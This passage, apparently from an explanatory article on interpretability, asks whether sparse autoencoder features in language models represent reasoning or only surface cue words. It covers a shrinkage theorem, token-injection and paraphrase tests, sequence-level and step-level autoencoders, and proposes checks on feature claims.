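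With a penalty of λ on every active feature, the best description reduces the size of each value by λ/2 and sets any value smaller than that to zero. If λ and b are both 1, the cutoff is 0.5. When the varied content spreads over 4 dimensions, its typical value in each is 1/√4 = 0.5, so some values stay above zero. The typical value falls to 0.25 over 16 dimensions and 0.125 over 64, where it is a quarter of the cutoff and almost all the values are set to zero.

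The theorem turns this into a limit. Measured by squared length, the expected share of the varied content that survives is at most

√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

The quantity u is the cutoff divided by the typical value. The proof also contains an exact expression, which gives much lower figures than the limit:

| Dimensions (m) | u | Upper limit | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
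| 16 | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

The cue loses λ/2 however many dimensions the rest occupies, so the description preserves most of the cue only when it is strong compared with the penalty. With λ = 1, a cue of strength 5 keeps 4.5, or 90%, a cue of strength 1 keeps half, and a cue of strength 0.5 or less disappears.

The corresponding limit is weaker for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features instead of using a penalty, as in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*. With 20 features, the limit falls below 100% only when the content spreads over about 300 dimensions.

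Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how real autoencoders train. It assumes a fixed dictionary with one feature per dimension. A real autoencoder learns its dictionary, usually with many more features than dimensions, and can learn a feature for any combination that recurs often enough.

The theorem also concerns how many dimensions a representation has, not whether it encodes words or reasoning. If a model represents the intermediate result 24 strongly along one direction, a sparse autoencoder should preserve it as easily as the word "wait". Even a representation with a few dimensions, like the helix for numbers, should lose much less than one with 64. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that one feature could capture reasoning in general, but not that features for particular quantities exist.

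### One feature for all reasoning

That distinction matters for the experiments too, because the criteria require a single feature to respond to every kind of reasoning. Multiplying 4 by 6, noticing a contradiction and choosing a method of proof may have little in common inside a model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out reasoning spread over many features, or features that combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning.

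A feature can take part in a calculation and still fail the criteria. The 6 + 9 feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active on a table of measurements and on a journal citation. The model was doing the same addition in both, but neither text looks like reasoning, so the feature would fail as unspecific. Yet it was active for the same operation in very different texts, which is what a paraphrase test is meant to check.

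Such a feature would probably never have become a candidate. Besides a high d, Ma and colleagues required a ROC-AUC of at least 0.6. ROC-AUC is the probability that a feature is more active on a random reasoning passage than on a random ordinary one, with ties usually counting as half. Even a feature that is never active on ordinary text would have to be active on at least a fifth of the reasoning passages to reach 0.6. A feature for 24 would be active on far fewer, because most passages don't involve that number. The selection therefore favors features that respond to what many chains have in common, and stock phrases are among the most common things in them.

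The experiments also measured features while models read passages they had not written, rather than while they solved problems. A 64-token passage often leaves out the question and most of the earlier steps. If it contains "Wait, that's wrong" but not the faulty calculation, the model has nothing to check. A feature that represents discovering an error while solving a problem might stay inactive, while a feature for the phrase would still activate. Repeating the injection and paraphrase tests while a model works on a complete problem would address this.

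### Features for longer passages

In *Beyond Token Scale*, a follow-up to the work of Ma and colleagues, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest that part of the difficulty lies in the autoencoders. They argue that an ordinary sparse autoencoder is rewarded for recording words and formatting because it has to reconstruct the activation at every token. They use two sentences to show how wording and reasoning can differ. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without a typical cue word, while "Please wait by the entrance" contains a cue word but no backtracking.

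Their alternative averages the activations over a stretch of 32 to 512 tokens and then looks for a few features that reconstruct the average. They trained this autoencoder and the token-level ones on the same text, using layer 21 of the open model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. After they removed the cue words from passages with backtracking, the features for longer stretches still detected 66% of the passages, while two kinds of token-level autoencoder detected fewer than 5%.

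The token-level result agrees with that of Ma and colleagues, but comes from a different model and a direct test of one kind of reasoning. The 66% result also shows that the model's activations contain information about backtracking beyond the cue words, which their experiments could not show. A token-level dictionary's failure to find such a representation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks one.

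Some token-level features capture more than surface form. In a random sample of 1,000 features from one ordinary autoencoder, 17.2% had a stable meaning that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 34.8% for the version that averages.

The model in this study was also reading finished text, so the features may describe what a passage is about. If so, a story about hikers who turn back at a blocked path should activate a feature for backtracking, even though the model isn't revising anything.

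*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) goes further toward capturing reasoning by encoding a chain one step at a time. The decoder receives the earlier steps as context, so the features only need to represent what the new step adds. In the pencil chain, the features for the step that subtracts 5 would not have to encode the 24 again.

### Paraphrase and token injection as standard checks

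If researchers present a feature as evidence of reasoning, these results give them good reason to test how it responds to changes in wording. Token injection tests whether words alone can activate the feature, and paraphrasing tests whether the feature depends on them. Both take little compute. Ma and colleagues needed about an hour on a single graphics processor to select and inject 100 features, and about two hours for the counterexamples. Testing only whether a model's answer changes under paraphrase cannot replace these checks, because the answer can stay the same while the features behind it change.

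*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) includes such tests as the fourth stage of a five-stage method for studying features. In its example task, a model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives an object. When the researchers replaced the places and objects with words that had not appeared in the autoencoder's training, the model's preference for the correct name fell only slightly, from 3.73 to 3.47 in logit difference. Deleting individual features had about the same effect as before on average, but the effect changed for some names. A feature-level finding can therefore hold under new wording, at least in a simple task where only a few nouns change, but an average can hide features for which it does not hold.

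Researchers should choose checks that fit the claim about a feature. If a feature supposedly represents the 24 in the pencil problem, they could insert "24" into a bus timetable and reword the quantity in the problem as "two dozen". A feature that is active on the bus number but not on "two dozen" represents the written number. If it is active only where there are 24 of something, it may represent the quantity, and activation patching can then test whether the model uses the feature.
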